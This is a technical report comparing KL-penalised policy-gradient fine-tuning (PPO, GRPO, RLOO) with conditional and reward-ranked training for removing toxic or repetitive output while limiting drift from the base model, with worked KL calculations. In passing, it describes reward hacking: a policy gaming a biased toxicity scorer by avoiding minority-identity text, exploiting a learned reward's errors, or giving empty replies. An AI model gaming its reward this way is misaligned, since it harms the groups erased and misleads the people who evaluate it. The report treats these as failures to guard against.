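# Removing unwanted behaviour from language models while staying close to the base model: KL-penalised policy gradients compared with conditional and reward-ranked training

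## The task, the two families of method and the meaning of drift

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Training on large amounts of web text gives it broad abilities, but also some behaviours its makers did not want, such as insults, phrases repeated in a loop and a needlessly hostile tone. Fine-tuning, a further and shorter round of training on a more specific signal, can reduce such behaviour, but it can also change much else about the model. Two families of fine-tuning method are designed to reduce unwanted behaviour while limiting other changes. They differ in how they use the training signal and in how far they tend to move the model from its original state.

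The task starts with a base model, π0, that sometimes gives an unwanted kind of reply. A scorer, which may be a trained classifier or a few lines of code that count repeated phrases, assigns each reply a number. The aim is a new model that no longer gives the unwanted replies but otherwise behaves like π0. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, call this a "minimal targeted update". They worry that fixing one problem creates another. They cite Xu and colleagues (2021), who fine-tuned a model on detoxified text and found that it became worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text that mentioned minority groups, and that the damage grew as fine-tuning continued.

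*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) calls this task "unlearning" and likens it to model editing, except that the signal is a reward instead of a particular data point. Elsewhere, "unlearning" often means making a model lose specific knowledge or the influence of specific training documents, which this task does not require. Only the frequency of the behaviour has to change. A model that has stopped writing slurs may still know all of them, and probably should, since a user may ask it whether a message is abusive.

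### Toxicity as the standing case

Toxicity has become the usual test case, largely because it has a free scorer and a public benchmark. The scorer is Perspective API, an online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, roughly defining a toxic comment as one that is rude or disrespectful and likely to make people leave a discussion.

The benchmark comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half to use the first half as a prompt. Prompts average about 12 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About 22,000 of them score as toxic and about 77,000 do not. For each prompt, the model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores every one.

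Two measures summarise the result. Average maximum toxicity, which Gehman and colleagues call expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. On the non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. On the toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. The far larger GPT-3 had almost the same scores.

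Both measures look at the worst of 25 replies, so they are well above the rate at which a user would see toxic text. If a model gives a toxic reply 2 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 per cent. GPT-2's 0.48 would correspond to a rate of about 2.6 per cent per reply if every prompt were equally risky. Since prompts differ, the true average rate must be at least that, and could be much higher.

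The number of samples therefore matters, as *Aya Model* (2024) warns in its toxicity tests. The same model, with 2 per cent of its replies toxic, would show a toxicity probability of 18 per cent with ten samples per prompt and 10 per cent with five. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, uses ten samples of up to 512 tokens each, while HELM, a widely used public benchmark suite, uses five. The average maximum toxicity also rises with the number of samples. For GPT-2 with no prompt, it is 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. The fraction of replies that are toxic, which HELM uses as its main figure, does not rise just because more samples are taken.

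A metric's name is also not a reliable guide to what it measures. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as the average score over outputs, expressed as a percentage. For Google's Gemma 7B on toxic prompts, it reports a toxicity probability of 98.41% and an average maximum score of 0.84, or 84%. An average cannot exceed the average of the maxima, so the description and the calculation probably differ.

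The scorer is a bigger difficulty. Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own judgments and found 88 per cent pairwise agreement on 100 human-written documents, but 80 per cent on 100 texts from GPT-2, with the correlation falling from 0.83 to 0.65. The scorer is therefore weaker on machine-written text, which is the kind that matters for fine-tuning. They also treat the score as a probability of toxicity, because Jigsaw calibrated it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers, objects that the calibration set was half toxic and half not. The two positions are compatible, but the balance of the calibration set affects what a score means. On a balanced set, a true probability of 0.5 means that the text carries no evidence either way. Among outputs of which 3 per cent are toxic, a reply with that score would be toxic about 3 per cent of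 the time, so the threshold of 0.5 is best read as a convention.

Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the service without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the original prompts with the 2023 version and found 11,676 toxic ones, compared with 21,744 in the published data. They also rescored the same stored outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method only a few months old, and its average maximum toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent. Lu and colleagues scored both Quark and their PPO baseline in 2022 but copied the other baselines' scores from a 2021 paper, so the comparison between Quark and PPO is more reliable than the others in that table.

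Perspective has two further problems for new experiments. The first is that it overrates the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English, so a model trained to lower its scores can earn reward by avoiding both. If Perspective is also used to evaluate the model, this avoidance counts as success. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity across much of the field. Lu and colleagues used Perspective for both training and evaluation, though they added human ratings. The second problem is that the service is closing. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day. The prompts will remain usable, but new scores will not be comparable with old ones. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets, and for new work they recommend human labels where possible or classifiers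 with public, versioned weights.

### Two ways to use a reward

Both families use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. The model being trained is called the policy, written π, because it is in effect a rule for choosing replies. The reward is the number the scorer gives a reply, and it is high when the unwanted behaviour is absent. A rollout is one reply sampled from the model during training.

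Policy-gradient methods act on the probabilities of the rollouts directly. The policy writes a batch, the scorer rewards it, and an update raises the log-probability of each rollout that did better than expected for its prompt and lowers that of each rollout that did worse. With nothing to hold it back, such training will follow the reward anywhere, so the usual objective subtracts a charge for distance from the base model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

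maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where x is a prompt, y a reply sampled from the policy, r the reward, KL the measure of distance defined below, and β the price of a unit of distance. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the best-known member of the family; it also limits the size of each single update.

The other family keeps the ordinary language-modelling objective of making given texts more probable. The reward only determines which texts the model is trained on or how they are labelled. In reward-ranked training, the model writes several replies to each prompt and is then trained on the highest-scoring ones as if a person had written them. Conditional training keeps the poor replies too. Every reply is labelled with its reward level, and when the model is used, the label for the top level is included in the prompt. Quark is a conditional method with an added KL penalty.

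The two families can make the same first update. If acceptable replies get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, with no further refinements, the policy-gradient update raises the log-probability of the acceptable rollouts and ignores the others, as training on filtered samples does. The KL penalty has no effect yet because the policy still equals the base model. The methods diverge once the policy has changed and it matters where the next training data comes from.

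Data are on-policy when the current version of the model generated them, and off-policy when they came from an earlier version or another source. Training is offline when it uses a fixed set of replies, and online when it keeps sampling new ones as the model changes. Off-policy data do not imply offline training, although writers sometimes treat the two terms as synonyms.

Likelihood training can be offline or online. One round of filtering is offline because the base model writes its replies once, the scorer removes the bad ones, and the rest form a fixed training file. Repeating the round with the updated model makes the method online. Lu and colleagues call Quark "online, off-policy". It is online because the current model writes new replies at intervals, and off-policy because these replies join a pool that still holds the older ones, and training draws on the whole pool. Reinforcement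 learning also has an offline branch, but Jiang and colleagues use the term only for the online kind. The choice of loss is separate from the choice of data, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which one mattered.

### KL divergence in both directions

Drift is the distance between the output distribution of the trained model and that of the base model. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two distributions p and q over replies,

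KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln[p(y)/q(y)],

with the sum running over all possible replies y. It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Because the average runs over samples from p, the order of the two matters.

To compute reverse KL, KL(π‖π0), one samples replies from the trained model and averages how much higher their log probability is under that model than under the base model. PPO fine-tuning penalises reverse KL, while Quark penalises forward KL, KL(π0‖π), which averages the opposite difference over the base model's replies. Papers don't all use the two names in the same way, so the order of the arguments is a better guide than the name. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), for instance, defines them relative to the distribution one wants to learn, which need not be the base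 model.

For example, suppose the base model gives an unwanted reply to a prompt with probability 0.2 (reward 0) and an acceptable one with probability 0.8 (reward 1). If we remove the unwanted reply and scale up the rest in proportion, each acceptable reply becomes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely. The new model gives only acceptable replies, so the reverse KL is ln 1.25 = −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223 nats. The forward KL is infinite because the new model gives zero probability to replies that the base model produces a fifth of the time, which puts a zero in the denominator of the log ratio.

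If training only cuts the unwanted reply to 0.02, the reverse KL is 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.8) + 0.02 · ln(0.02/0.2) = 0.153 nats. The forward KL is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.98) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.02) = 0.298 nats. Other levels follow from the same two formulas:

| Probability of the unwanted reply after training | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.044 |
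| 0.02 | 0.153 | 0.298 |
| 0.002 | 0.211 | 0.744 |
| 0 | 0.223 | infinite |

As the behaviour vanishes, the reverse KL levels off, while the forward KL grows by about 0.46 nats for every further tenfold cut in the behaviour's probability. A measured forward KL stays finite because a language model never gives any reply a probability of exactly zero, but a penalty on it still hinders the last stages of removal far more than a penalty on reverse KL does.

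The 0.223 nats are also the least that full removal can cost in reverse KL, and the proof is short. Call the rescaled model p*. On every acceptable reply π0 equals 0.8 · p*. So for any model p that gives only acceptable replies, ln(p/π0) = ln(p/p*) + ln(1/0.8) at each reply, and averaging over p gives

KL(p‖π0) = KL(p‖p*) + 0.223.

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when p is p*. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) gives the general version of this argument and explains why p* is an attractive target. If one acceptable reply was three times as likely as another under the base model, it is still three times as likely under p*. Zhang and colleagues arrive at the same distribution as the solution to their minimal targeted update. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reaches it through probability theory, by conditioning the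 base model on its output being inoffensive.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) also derives the minimum KL divergence from the base model needed for partial removal. If a share A of the base model's replies is acceptable, raising that share to μ requires at least μ · ln(μ/A) + (1 − μ) · ln((1 − μ)/(1 − A)) nats. With A = 0.8 and μ = 0.98 this is the 0.153 above, and as μ approaches 1 it rises to −ln A. The minimum is larger when the base model behaves worse, so a model with only one acceptable reply in ten would need at least 2.3 nats for full removal.

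Training is meant to cause some drift, because a model at zero KL from its base keeps all of the unwanted behaviour. Only the excess drift, the KL(p‖p*) term, is a fault, and it can be large. Suppose the example has 100 acceptable replies, each with probability 0.008 under the base model, and the trained model always gives the same one. It earns the maximum reward of 1, but its reverse KL is −ln 0.008 = 4.83 nats, which is 4.61 more than necessary. Dymetman stresses that a yes-or-no reward cannot distinguish this model from p*, since every model that gives only acceptable replies earns the same reward. Separating the two requires something outside the reward, such as the KL penalty. He also notes that a real network may be unable to represent p* exactly, even for quite simple scorers, so training may not get the KL down to the minimum of 0.223.

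However, a low reverse KL is only weak evidence that training has preserved useful behaviour, because deleting replies raises it little, whether or not the deletion was intended. Suppose training removes the unwanted reply and, by accident, also a useful kind of reply that made up 1 per cent of the base model's output. The reverse KL rises from −ln 0.8 to −ln 0.79, or from 0.223 to 0.236, a difference few experiments would detect. The forward KL would rise sharply with the loss of the useful reply, but it rises just as sharply with the loss of the toxic replies that training was meant to remove.

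### Measuring drift in practice

Experimenters estimate KL by sampling, because they cannot sum over all possible replies. For reverse KL, the trained model writes replies to a set of prompts, both models assign a log-probability to each reply, and the average difference is the estimate. This estimate depends largely on the choice of prompts. If the base model never misbehaves on a prompt, no drift is necessary and any KL is excess, whereas a large KL may be justified on a prompt where it nearly always misbehaves. A single average over both kinds of prompt hides this difference, and measuring them separately takes almost no extra work. The KL of a whole reply is the sum of its tokens' contributions, so per-token and per-reply figures can differ by a factor of hundreds.

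Even a carefully estimated KL measures only how far the model's distribution moved, not whether the change did harm. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that KL on the new task closely tracks the loss of old abilities, while *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a moderate correlation of 0.52, with KL estimated on 100 examples.

Many papers on toxicity report perplexity in place of KL. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low for text to which a given model assigns high probability. Lu and colleagues compute it for their trained model's outputs under GPT2-XL, a larger model than the GPT2-large they started from, and offer it "as a proxy for how much the model deviates from the original model". It is a poor proxy because it measures fluency under GPT2-XL and does not involve the base model at all. Two models could write equally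 fluent text about entirely different things and score alike. Computing perplexity under the base model instead would not be enough, because reverse KL also depends on how widely the trained model spreads its probability, which perplexity leaves out. The collapsed model above, with its single reply, could score better than the base model's own samples if that reply were an ordinary sentence.

Perplexity can also be computed from the probabilities the trained model assigns to a fixed body of human writing, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments on repetition, which use Wikipedia text. This measure more closely resembles forward KL, because it rises when the model loses the ability to produce things people write. However, it cannot show what the model itself writes. An average over a large corpus can also hide damage to a small part of it, so the harm to text about minority groups might go unnoticed.

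Diversity measures are meant to detect collapse. The usual one counts the distinct sequences of two or three words in a text and divides by the text's length, so repetition within a reply lowers the score. If the score is calculated separately for each reply, it cannot detect a model that gives everyone the same well-varied answer. No version can detect a change of subject or opinion that leaves the variety of wording intact.

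Scores on unrelated benchmarks, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension for a model trained against toxicity, come closest to measuring what users care about, which is whether the model can still do its other work. But they can reveal forgetting only on the tasks tested, and a model may keep the same scores even though its tone, answer length or willingness to discuss certain groups of people has changed.

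## Fine-tuning by policy gradient with a KL penalty

Policy-gradient fine-tuning weighs the reward a model earns against the drift needed to earn it. For a single prompt, the penalised objective from the previous section is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π0),

with β again the price of one nat of drift. The objective has an exact optimum, so it is possible to work out what a given β asks for before training anything.

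### The optimum and what β does to it

Reverse KL is itself an average over the policy's samples, so both terms fit inside one average, and the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = E[r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π0(y))] = −β · E[ln(π(y) / (π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))].

The quantity π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Call its sum over all replies Z. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

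π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give a proof along these lines.

In the running example, the rewards are 0 and 1, and 20 per cent of the base model's replies are unwanted. With β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is 1 for the unwanted reply and e², or 7.39, for the acceptable ones. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives weights of 0.2 and 5.91, so the unwanted share falls to 0.2/6.11, or 3.3 per cent, with a KL divergence of 0.124 nats from the base model. The objective is then 0.967 − 0.5 · 0.124 = 0.905, compared with 0.8 for the base model. Full removal scores 0.888, because its divergence of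 0.223 nats increases the penalty by more than removing the last 3.3 per cent increases the expected reward.

| β | Unwanted replies at the optimum | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.2% | 0.016 |
| 1 | 8.4% | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.124 |
| 0.2 | 0.17% | 0.213 |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.223 |

The optimal policy divides the base model's odds of an unwanted reply by e^(1/β). This factor is the same for every prompt, which is awkward if the base model is much worse on some prompts than on others. On a prompt where 90 per cent of the base model's replies are unwanted, β = 0.5 still leaves 55 per cent unwanted, and reducing that to 3.3 per cent requires a β of about 0.18. Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so a value of β copied from another project is of little use unless the rewards are on the same scale.

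As β approaches zero in this example, π* approaches p*, the base model with the unwanted replies deleted and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. This depends on the reward having only two values, whereas a classifier returns a graded score. Suppose two harmless replies score 0.95 and 0.90. At β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the base model's ratio of their probabilities by only 1.11 in favour of the higher-scoring reply. At β = 0.01, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. A small β therefore turns unimportant differences in score, which may be pure classifier noise, into large changes among the acceptable replies. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) places practical training between the two extremes, where the model moves enough to improve behaviour but not so much that the reward is pushed outside the range where it is reliable.

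### The collapse argument and the Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximising reward without the penalty turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. If one reply scores higher than all the others, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives that reply, since any probability on other replies lowers the average. They distinguish this from two more familiar problems, poor exploration and inaccurate scoring. Better exploration would not change the optimum, and even if a perfect scorer picked the top reply, nobody would want a language model to produce nothing else.

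This argument is conclusive when the reward is graded and has a single best reply. It is weaker when the reward is yes-or-no, because p* and a collapsed model then receive the same reward, as Dymetman noted. A model can therefore maximise the objective with or without collapsing, and which of these happens depends on sampling noise and the optimiser.

The penalty turns reward maximisation into a form of Bayesian inference. The formula for π* matches Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior, exp(r/β) in the role of the likelihood, and π* as the posterior. Maximising J is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π*). This is variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior that is easy to write down but hard to sample from. KL(π‖π*) is different from the penalty, KL(π‖π0).

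This reading is useful in practice because it separates two faults with different remedies. The target may be wrong because the scorer or β is badly chosen, or training may have failed to reach a good target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this task, because maximising reward without minimising divergence leads to degeneration, while minimising divergence alone works well. This is mostly a dispute about description, since the penalised objective has the same gradient under either name. They also concede that their account does not yet explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL in earlier experiments, and that it offers little help in choosing hyperparameters.

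### Distribution matching

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) start by defining the target distribution. They set conditions that the new model's output must meet, then choose the distribution that meets them with the smallest KL from the base model. When the condition is that every reply must be acceptable, this distribution is p*.

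Conditions can also concern proportions, for example that half of all generated biographies should be about women. No ordinary reward can express this, because a single biography can neither meet nor break such a condition. The target is then π0(y) · exp(λ · φ(y)), normalised, where φ is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and a fitting procedure chooses λ to give the desired share. This is the formula for π* again, with λ in place of 1/β. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues object that β has no clear meaning, but with a yes-or-no reward, each β corresponds to a proportion of acceptable replies. In the running example, choosing β = 0.5 is the same as asking for 96.7 per cent acceptable replies.

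Training then minimises KL(p‖π), where p is the target. This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises a policy for giving too little probability to any reply the target includes. To estimate the gradient, the method samples replies from a proposal distribution q and weights each one by p(y)/q(y). If q is the base model and p is p*, every acceptable reply has the same weight and every unwanted one has weight zero, so the first round is exactly likelihood training on filtered samples. Later, the current policy replaces q whenever it is closer to the target than q is.

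Khalifa and colleagues tested distribution matching on GPT-2 with 17 conditions, each requiring a certain word, topic or classifier label. They compared it with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and with PPO plus a KL penalty. REINFORCE reached a high reward early, but it moved far from GPT-2 and its output was repetitive. Penalised PPO earned slightly more reward than distribution matching, but its output was less varied and its training less stable. Distribution matching stayed closest to GPT-2, but its output still did not always meet the conditions when training stopped.

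In 10,000 samples for the label "very positive", the penalised PPO model produced one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism 4,418 times and another sentence 3,560 times. A yes-or-no reward leaves the relative frequencies of positive sentences unchanged, so the optimum π* would be this repetitive only if GPT-2's own positive output were. Training had not reached the optimum, so a KL penalty in the objective does not by itself prevent collapse. On six similar tasks, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues again found that the penalty limited how far PPO drifted from the base model but did not prevent a loss of diversity.

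These comparisons are limited as evidence about removing a behaviour. The same small group developed distribution matching and ran both sets of tests, using only GPT-2. The tasks also required features that GPT-2 rarely produces. The word "Wikileaks" appeared in about 8 of every 100,000 samples, so making every sample include it requires a KL divergence from GPT-2 of at least −ln 0.00008, or 9.4 nats. Removing a reply that occurs a fifth of the time requires at least −ln 0.8, or 0.223 nats.

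### One iteration of PPO

PPO approaches π* through many small updates. One iteration runs as follows.

1. The current policy, kept as a frozen copy π_old, writes replies to a batch of prompts. The program stores the log-probability of every token under both π_old and the base model.
2. The scorer gives each complete reply one number.
3. Each token incurs a charge of β · (ln π_old(token) − ln π0(token)), given the text before it. A token that the policy gives probability 0.3 and the base model 0.2 costs 0.41β, while a token that has become less likely than it was earns a credit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, with these charges spread along the reply and the scorer's number added at the end.
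4. A value network estimates, at each point in the reply, how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token measures how much better things turned out than this estimate. If the expected reward drops from 0.8 to 0.3 when the word "idiot" appears, that word receives an advantage of about −0.5, although the scorer only ever saw the whole reply.
5. The optimiser takes one or more gradient steps on the batch, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering the others. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio π/π_old for a token beyond 1 + ε or below 1 − ε, where ε is often 0.2. The updated policy then becomes the new π_old.

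The textbook account makes PPO sound tidier than it is, and its practical instability is a subject for a later section.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the previous iteration's policy, while the KL penalty discourages it from moving away from the base model. Suppose a token has probability 0.10 under the base model and each iteration raises it by the full 20 per cent that clipping allows. After ten iterations its probability is 0.10 · 1.2¹⁰, or 0.62, so with clipping alone the policy can drift any distance from the base model in small steps. The KL penalty would by then subtract β · ln 6.2, or 1.8β, from the reward each time the token appears. This pulls the policy back towards the base model, but without clipping a single bad batch can still change the policy too much.

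### GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE

The value network is often about as large as the policy and also has to be trained. GRPO avoids the need for one by sampling several replies to the same prompt and comparing their rewards. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025, *Rewarding the Unlikely*). Every token in the reply gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss as a separate term.

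In a group of eight replies with one unwanted, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the unwanted reply has an advantage of −2.65 and each acceptable one has +0.38. Dividing by 0.33 triples the weight of the reward relative to a KL term that sits outside the division. The β in the configuration file therefore differs from the β in the formula for π*, by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt.

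A group whose eight replies are all acceptable gives no reward signal. This happens in 17 per cent of groups when the unwanted behaviour occurs in 20 per cent of replies, and in 85 per cent of groups when it occurs in 2 per cent. The KL term still acts on those groups, pulling the policy towards a base model that shows the unwanted behaviour. He et al. handle uninformative groups by collecting replies with a non-zero advantage in a buffer and updating only when the buffer is full.

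Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) also compares replies within a group, but it subtracts the mean reward of the other replies and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the same group of eight, the unwanted reply gets 0 − 1 = −1 and each acceptable one gets 1 − 6/7 ≈ 0.14. Subtracting this mean reduces noise without biasing the gradient, because the mean does not depend on the reply being judged. In its basic form, RLOO treats the whole reply as one action and takes one step per fresh batch, so it needs no clipping. Neither method can attribute a low reward to a particular word, as the value network does in step 4.

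### Estimating the KL and placing it

All of these methods estimate the KL from the replies they sample. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) compares three single-sample estimators, which practitioners call k1, k2 and k3. Each is a function of w = π0(y)/π(y). In the running example, after training has cut the probability of the unwanted reply to 2 per cent, the true reverse KL is 0.153 nats and the estimators behave as follows.

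| Estimator | On an acceptable reply | On the unwanted reply | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = −ln w | 0.203 | −2.303 | 0.153 | 0.35 |
| k2 = ½(ln w)² | 0.021 | 2.651 | 0.073 | 0.37 |
| k3 = w − 1 − ln w | 0.019 | 6.697 | 0.153 | 0.93 |

Both k1 and k3 are right on average, while k2 is off by half. Practitioners usually prefer k3 because it is never negative and is supposed to be less noisy. It is less noisy near the base model. When the unwanted reply is at 18 per cent, k3 has a standard deviation of 0.002, compared with 0.050 for k1. In the table, however, k3 is the noisiest of the three. It becomes very large on replies that training has made much rarer, and training here is meant to make some replies much rarer.

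An accurate estimate of the KL can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy alters its average KL in two ways, by changing the log ratio of each reply and by changing how often each reply comes up. If the estimate is placed in the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the change in the log ratios. Subtracting it from the reward captures only the change in frequencies, because the program then treats the estimate as a fixed number. For k1, the changes in the log ratios average to zero because probabilities must sum to 1. Using k1 in the reward therefore gives the exact gradient on average, while using it in the loss adds only noise.

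In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They used RLOO to train the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with an exact answer check. The table below shows their results beside the pull in the running example, again with the unwanted reply at 2 per cent. The pull is the slope of the penalty, before multiplying by β, with respect to the log-odds of the unwanted reply. A positive number means the penalty pushes the policy back towards the base model.

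| Estimator and position | Pull towards the base model | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.049 | – |
| k1 in the reward | 0.049 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | unstable in several runs |
| k2 in the loss | 0.049 | not tested |
| k3 in the reward | −0.131 | full or partial collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | 0.180 | stable |

The entry for k3 in the reward has the wrong sign, which may explain why the runs collapsed. A reply that has become rare receives a penalty of 6.7β, so training makes it rarer still and the penalty grows. This increases the drift that the penalty was meant to limit.

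The most common choice is k3 in the loss, which the GRPO papers made popular. Tang and Munos show that its gradient is that of the forward KL, KL(π0‖π), which they call the reverse KL. If each reply is treated as a single choice, the optimum at β = 0.5 leaves 7.0 per cent unwanted replies, compared with 3.3 per cent under what this report calls reverse KL. At β = 0.1, the figures are 1.8 and 0.001 per cent. Lowering β helps much less than the formula for π* suggests, because the rate of unwanted replies shrinks only in proportion to β. In a real reply of many tokens, the match with forward KL is looser, because the policy, not the base model, writes the text before each token.

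Tang and Munos regard the use of k3 in the loss as a bug. It need not be one, since Quark penalises forward KL on purpose, but anyone who relies on the formula for π* when tuning β will get unexpected results. The practical effect depends on how far the policy has to move. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar reward for the same KL. When they trained the 8-billion model to imitate a 70-billion one, starting far from its target, token-level k3 in the loss made little progress, while the correct version steadily reduced the KL.

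They also point out that even a correct per-token gradient in the loss is incomplete, because it leaves out the effect of each token on later ones. An early word can lead the rest of a reply into text the base model would hardly ever write. In their imitation experiment, gradients that included this effect reduced the KL faster. PPO avoids the problem by putting the KL penalty in the reward, so the advantage of an early token includes the penalties on later tokens.

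In Shah and colleagues' tests at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss for both models. The average relative gain for Qwen was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions outside the training task. For Llama it was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent outside the training task, so the results do not show whether the benefit is generally larger on the training task or outside it. Shah and colleagues measured entropy and forward KL during training but could not explain the difference between the two methods from either.

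Placing the same estimator in both the reward and the loss also restores the correct gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes another fix for those who want the term in the loss, reporting the value of k3 but using the gradient of k2. All these guarantees assume that the replies were sampled from the current policy. If the policy has been updated since sampling, k2 in the loss is biased too, though generally less than the alternatives. For new work on removing a behaviour, k1 in the reward is the sensible default, and Shah and colleagues list the settings that select it in three widely used training libraries.

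### Choosing β, and the case for zero

With a fixed β, the penalty per unit of KL stays constant, and the amount of drift depends on how much reward it gains. An adaptive scheme instead sets a target KL, raising β slightly whenever the measured KL exceeds the target and lowering it when the KL falls short. This removes the need to match β to the scale of the reward. The minimum-KL formula from the previous section suggests a starting target of 0.153 nats for a cut from 20 to 2 per cent. But the controller uses only the total KL, which does not separate drift that removes toxic replies from drift that narrows the range of harmless ones. If the unwanted behaviour has already gone and the KL is still below the target, the controller will lower β and allow more drift for no benefit.

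Another way to loosen the constraint is to reset the reference periodically, replacing π0 with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, shows that k rounds of this are equivalent in theory to a single round with β/k, since each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β). In its experiments with a learned reward model, the two procedures reached similar scores on that model, but resets gave significantly higher true reward. How training reaches a given score therefore matters, and the formula for the optimum doesn't capture this. The drawback of resets, when the goal is a minimal change, is that after the first one the objective no longer refers to the original base model.

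Many recent recipes for training models to reason drop the penalty. Their rewards are verifiable, so a program can check whether the answer is right. Shah and colleagues report that DAPO, a well-known recipe of this kind, drops the penalty so that the model can explore further from its starting point and the training hardware need not hold a copy of the base model. Their own results partly support this choice. Lower β gave higher scores in the mathematics runs with a stable placement, and training without any KL term did best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code.

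The KL penalty was still useful in that setting. When Shah et al. sampled from a policy several versions old, as large training systems do to save time, training without a KL term became unstable. Adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilised it. He et al. trained a model to write formal proofs, which can be checked perfectly. GRPO made the model more likely to succeed in a single attempt, but given several hundred attempts per theorem it did worse than its base model, because training rarely raised the probability of unusual correct proofs. Increasing the KL coefficient from 0.02 to 0.10 helped prevent this decline but did not by itself bring much improvement.

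The memory saving is the only argument for β = 0 that fully applies when a learned scorer is used to remove a behaviour. Exploration matters little when four in five replies are already acceptable and the policy needs to move only a fraction of a nat from the base model. A learned scorer also can't be trusted in the way an exact checker can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* justifies the penalty on the grounds that the policy can exploit errors in a learned reward, and Perspective's bias against text that mentions minority groups is one such error. A deterministic scorer isn't necessarily safer, because an empty reply satisfies a program that counts repeated phrases.

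The goals differ as well. Users lose little if a model always solves an equation by the same correct method. A minimal update, however, is supposed to preserve the rest of the model's distribution, and the KL penalty is the only term in the objective that encourages this. On-policy training tends to stay fairly close to the base model even without a penalty, as a later section describes, so a short run with β = 0 may do no visible harm. Zero is therefore a reasonable setting to include in a comparison, but the results from mathematics and code don't justify making it the default here.

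## Training on the highest-scoring samples

Reward-ranked training replaces PPO's advantages, clipping and value network with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. One round runs as follows.

1. The current model writes n replies to each prompt.
2. The scorer gives each reply a number.
3. A selection rule keeps the highest-scoring reply to each prompt, or every reply above a threshold.
4. Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the kept replies, using the same loss as ordinary language-model training.
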